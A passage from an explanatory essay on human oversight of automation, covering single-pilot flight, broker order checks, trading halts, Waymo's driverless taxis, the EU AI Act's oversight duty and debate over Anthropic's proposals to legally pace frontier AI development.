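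The danger is that something goes wrong while one pilot is asleep. Earlier research suggests grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. This grogginess had no visible effect on crews' performance in the simulator, although few pilots took part. But crews found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. Most participants also struggled to stick to the waiting period after waking, and several said a fixed period wouldn't work on real flights.

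The project concluded that it could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two in current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). This is weaker than finding that flying with one pilot is dangerous. The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to help the crew, so the researchers couldn't judge how well those systems would work. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) goes further and questions whether anyone could ever reduce the risks to a tolerable level, but it represents pilots, whose jobs are at stake.

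Airliners still have a second pilot largely because the industry had to prove that removing one was safe. If a crash costs $3 billion in lives and property, a second pilot who costs $2,000 a flight is worth paying for only if they prevent at least one crash per 1.5 million flights. Fatal airliner accidents are already several times rarer than that. No simulator experiment could detect such a small difference, so critics would have struggled to prove that removing the pilot was unsafe. But EASA requires the industry to show "an equivalent or higher level of safety", and the industry couldn't prove that either.

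The United States has recently required a second pilot on some smaller jets that used to fly with one. For 40 years the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, though the aircraft normally need two. The exemptions covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The FAA withdrew them in September 2026 because of "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). According to an AI-generated summary beside Godlewski's article, Citations with one pilot had twice the accident rate of those with two. Even if this is right, bad training could explain part of the difference.

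Airline crews are still under pressure. *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 statement from the ITF, an international federation of transport unions, says that some airlines support the manufacturers' plans and that the motive is cost. EASA is also moving towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Better software might eventually provide the proof that was missing in 2025.

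### Checking orders before they reach the exchange

In stockbroking, competition led some brokers to drop a check on orders, and a rule later restored it. Traders normally need a broker to reach a US exchange. By the late 2000s, some brokers let their fastest clients send orders to the exchange under the broker's name while bypassing the broker's controls. Clients wanted this "naked access" because every check slowed their orders by a fraction of a second, and a broker that insisted on checking could lose them to one that didn't. Aite Group, a research firm, estimated that naked access accounted for 38% of US share trading in 2009.

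The SEC banned unfiltered access to exchanges with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in November 2010. A broker must have automatic controls that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these settings itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that the system complies.

Under the rule, people decide in advance how much the firm can risk, and software applies their decision to each order. No one has to approve individual orders, which would be impossible at this speed. Chakrabarty, Jain, Shkilko and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, found that very fast trading declined after the ban and that this didn't raise investors' trading costs.

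Knight Capital still had no effective limit about a year after the rule took effect, so firms can ignore it until something goes wrong.

A trading error at Citigroup in London shows why an automatic limit is safer than a warning. In May 2022 a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion by mistake. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. A pop-up listed warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without reading to the end. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024 and criticised it for having no control that would have rejected the whole order.

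### Stopping the market to think

Trading halts take effect later, when prices are already moving. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. Exchanges also pause trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds.

A much shorter pause seems to have helped during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. As the price of share index futures collapsed, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stopped trading in them for five seconds. Buyers then returned and prices began to recover, according to the regulators' joint investigation. Five seconds is barely enough time for a person to read a screen, so the pause probably helped more by interrupting the algorithms' reactions to each other than by giving people time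 to think.

The 15-minute halts were mainly tested in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell to the 7% limit on four days. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. It found no significant sign that traders had rushed to sell as the index neared the limit. But the exchanges helped judge their own system, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

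China's experience with trading halts was much worse. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closing for the day when it fell 7%. The market reached both limits that day. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 15 minutes, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the system the same day.

A halt can cause the selling it is meant to stop. An investor who needs to sell today and sees the index down 4.5% has a good reason to sell before the market shuts. If thousands do this, they push the fall to 5%. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two points would lock investors in overnight. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues show in a theoretical model that a halt can lower prices and make them more volatile as the limit gets closer. The halts weren't the only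 cause of the selling in China, though, since the market fell about 5% again on 11 January without them.

Halts in single securities can also spread confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders keep a fund's price in line with the value of its basket, but they couldn't work out that value while some of the shares weren't trading. Several funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. A pause helps only if somebody can use it to find out more or bring in money, and these pauses made both harder.

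### Taxis without drivers

Regulators have allowed taxis, unlike airliners, to operate with no one at the controls. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune reported in November that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is Waymo's own analysis, but the difference is so large that modest errors in the comparison wouldn't remove it. It doesn't show that the cars have fewer fatal crashes, because at the average US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance. The analysis also doesn't include Waymo cars with attentive people at the wheel, so it can't show whether a human supervisor would have made them safer.

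People still help remotely. When a car's software can't determine what to do, for example at a blocked road, it contacts an assistant, who can suggest a route but doesn't steer. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

That works as long as the cars don't all need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stopped in the road.

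Other people watch the fleet as a whole. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped buses about 20 times in the autumn of 2025. Waymo changed its software, but the school district recorded more violations, and in December the company issued a recall. A software update can correct the same fault in thousands of cars, but every car has the fault until the update works.

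On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered an area closed for construction and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

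California decided which roads the whole fleet could use, rather than requiring a driver in every car. This leaves routine driving to a machine that seems to do it better, while people keep control of a decision they have time to consider.

Removing the driver also raises λ, because Waymo can't blame a crash on an inattentive person at the wheel. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

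A regulator can take a whole fleet off the road at once, but it depends on honest reporting to know what the cars have done. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the incident. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

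### Europe's duty to keep a person watching

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

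The duty covers every firm that offers such a system in the EU, so none can gain an advantage there by removing its overseers, but competition between countries can still delay the law. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for systems such as hiring software and in August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices. An amendment has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The European Commission argued that the technical standards weren't ready, and it proposed the change as part of a wider effort to make European companies more competitive.

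Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has a more basic objection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people often can't provide the oversight such policies require. The policies can then do harm by making faulty software look safe and shifting the blame onto its users. For example, a council might buy a program that wrongly flags parents as dangerous, and reassure the public that a social worker always decides. If she trusts the program and a family suffers, the council can blame her, although it chose the program and gave her 60 cases a day.

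The earlier examples of radiologists and Patriot crews support Green's first point. Article 14 mentions automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, and flawed advice misled even physicians with training in AI.

Some laws give companies an extra reason to employ a token overseer. EU data protection law restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid the restriction by hiring someone to approve everything. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

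Green would require public agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that their planned form of oversight works, before they use the algorithm. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Aviation regulators place the burden of proof in the same way. European regulators could do something similar by reading "effectively" in Article 14 as a requirement for test results. Airport X-ray machines can already produce such results by inserting images of fake weapons into pictures of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. An employer could test its overseers in the same way by giving them wrong AI recommendations, as long as nobody acted on those recommendations.

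### Developers who ask for a speed limit

Some AI developers now want the law to bind them too. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that commercial incentives can create "a race to the bottom" on safety. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, a step the company could take alone. But he said limiting the speed of progress required coordination across the industry, which would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

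On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposal includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on using AI to speed up AI research, and broader control over the pace of progress. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and the government could block training or a release. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and points out that no new laws had followed in the eleven weeks since his first essay.

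Amodei doesn't think competition always lowers standards. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few did, he says, rivals became much more interested in those practices. This could keep λ from falling, since careless companies would find it harder to hire. But the evidence is his own recollection, and he has an interest in people believing it.

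Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety, security and related work. Anthropic chose to wait despite this close competition and despite having new shareholders to satisfy, having made its stock market debut only 11 days before the announcement (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

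The effect on the race may be tiny. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate of two to three days' delay to dangerous capabilities, based on a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

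A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much different waits would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

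| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
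| 60-day wait for every new model (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power (Larsen and Dean) | Rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress | About a year |

These estimates aren't independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published their estimate on the project's blog. Lifland wants a full pause, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable. A short delay to capabilities can still be useful. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its model harder to steal, the benefit doesn't depend on how much later the model arrives. But the estimates suggest that one company's restraint gains little time.

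A common limit also needs a measure that companies can't easily manipulate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but companies could game it. They argue that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text less accurately, so it might stay within the limit.

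### Who would gain from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but that companies making small, specialised models can't. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue and all of it at a start-up with $50 million.

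Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as long as the exemption didn't cover dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and modify.

Even with an exemption, incumbents would have another advantage, because if every company slows down equally, the leader stays in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

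Sacks had already told the companies in September that they could agree not to build superintelligence. He said they didn't need antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He would rely on product liability and market pressure instead of government approval. Europe is also extending liability. From 9 December 2026, its rules treat standalone software as a product whose maker can be liable even when not at fault.

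Liability raises λ and lets each company choose its own safeguards, which makes it harder for incumbents to write rules that suit them. But it can't make a company pay more than it owns, so it is weakest against the catastrophes Amodei fears. It also leaves a careful company exposed to a faster rival willing to take the risk. A speed limit would deal with both problems, and Karpf's objection would carry less weight if a public agency set the limit and could tighten it against the leading companies' wishes.
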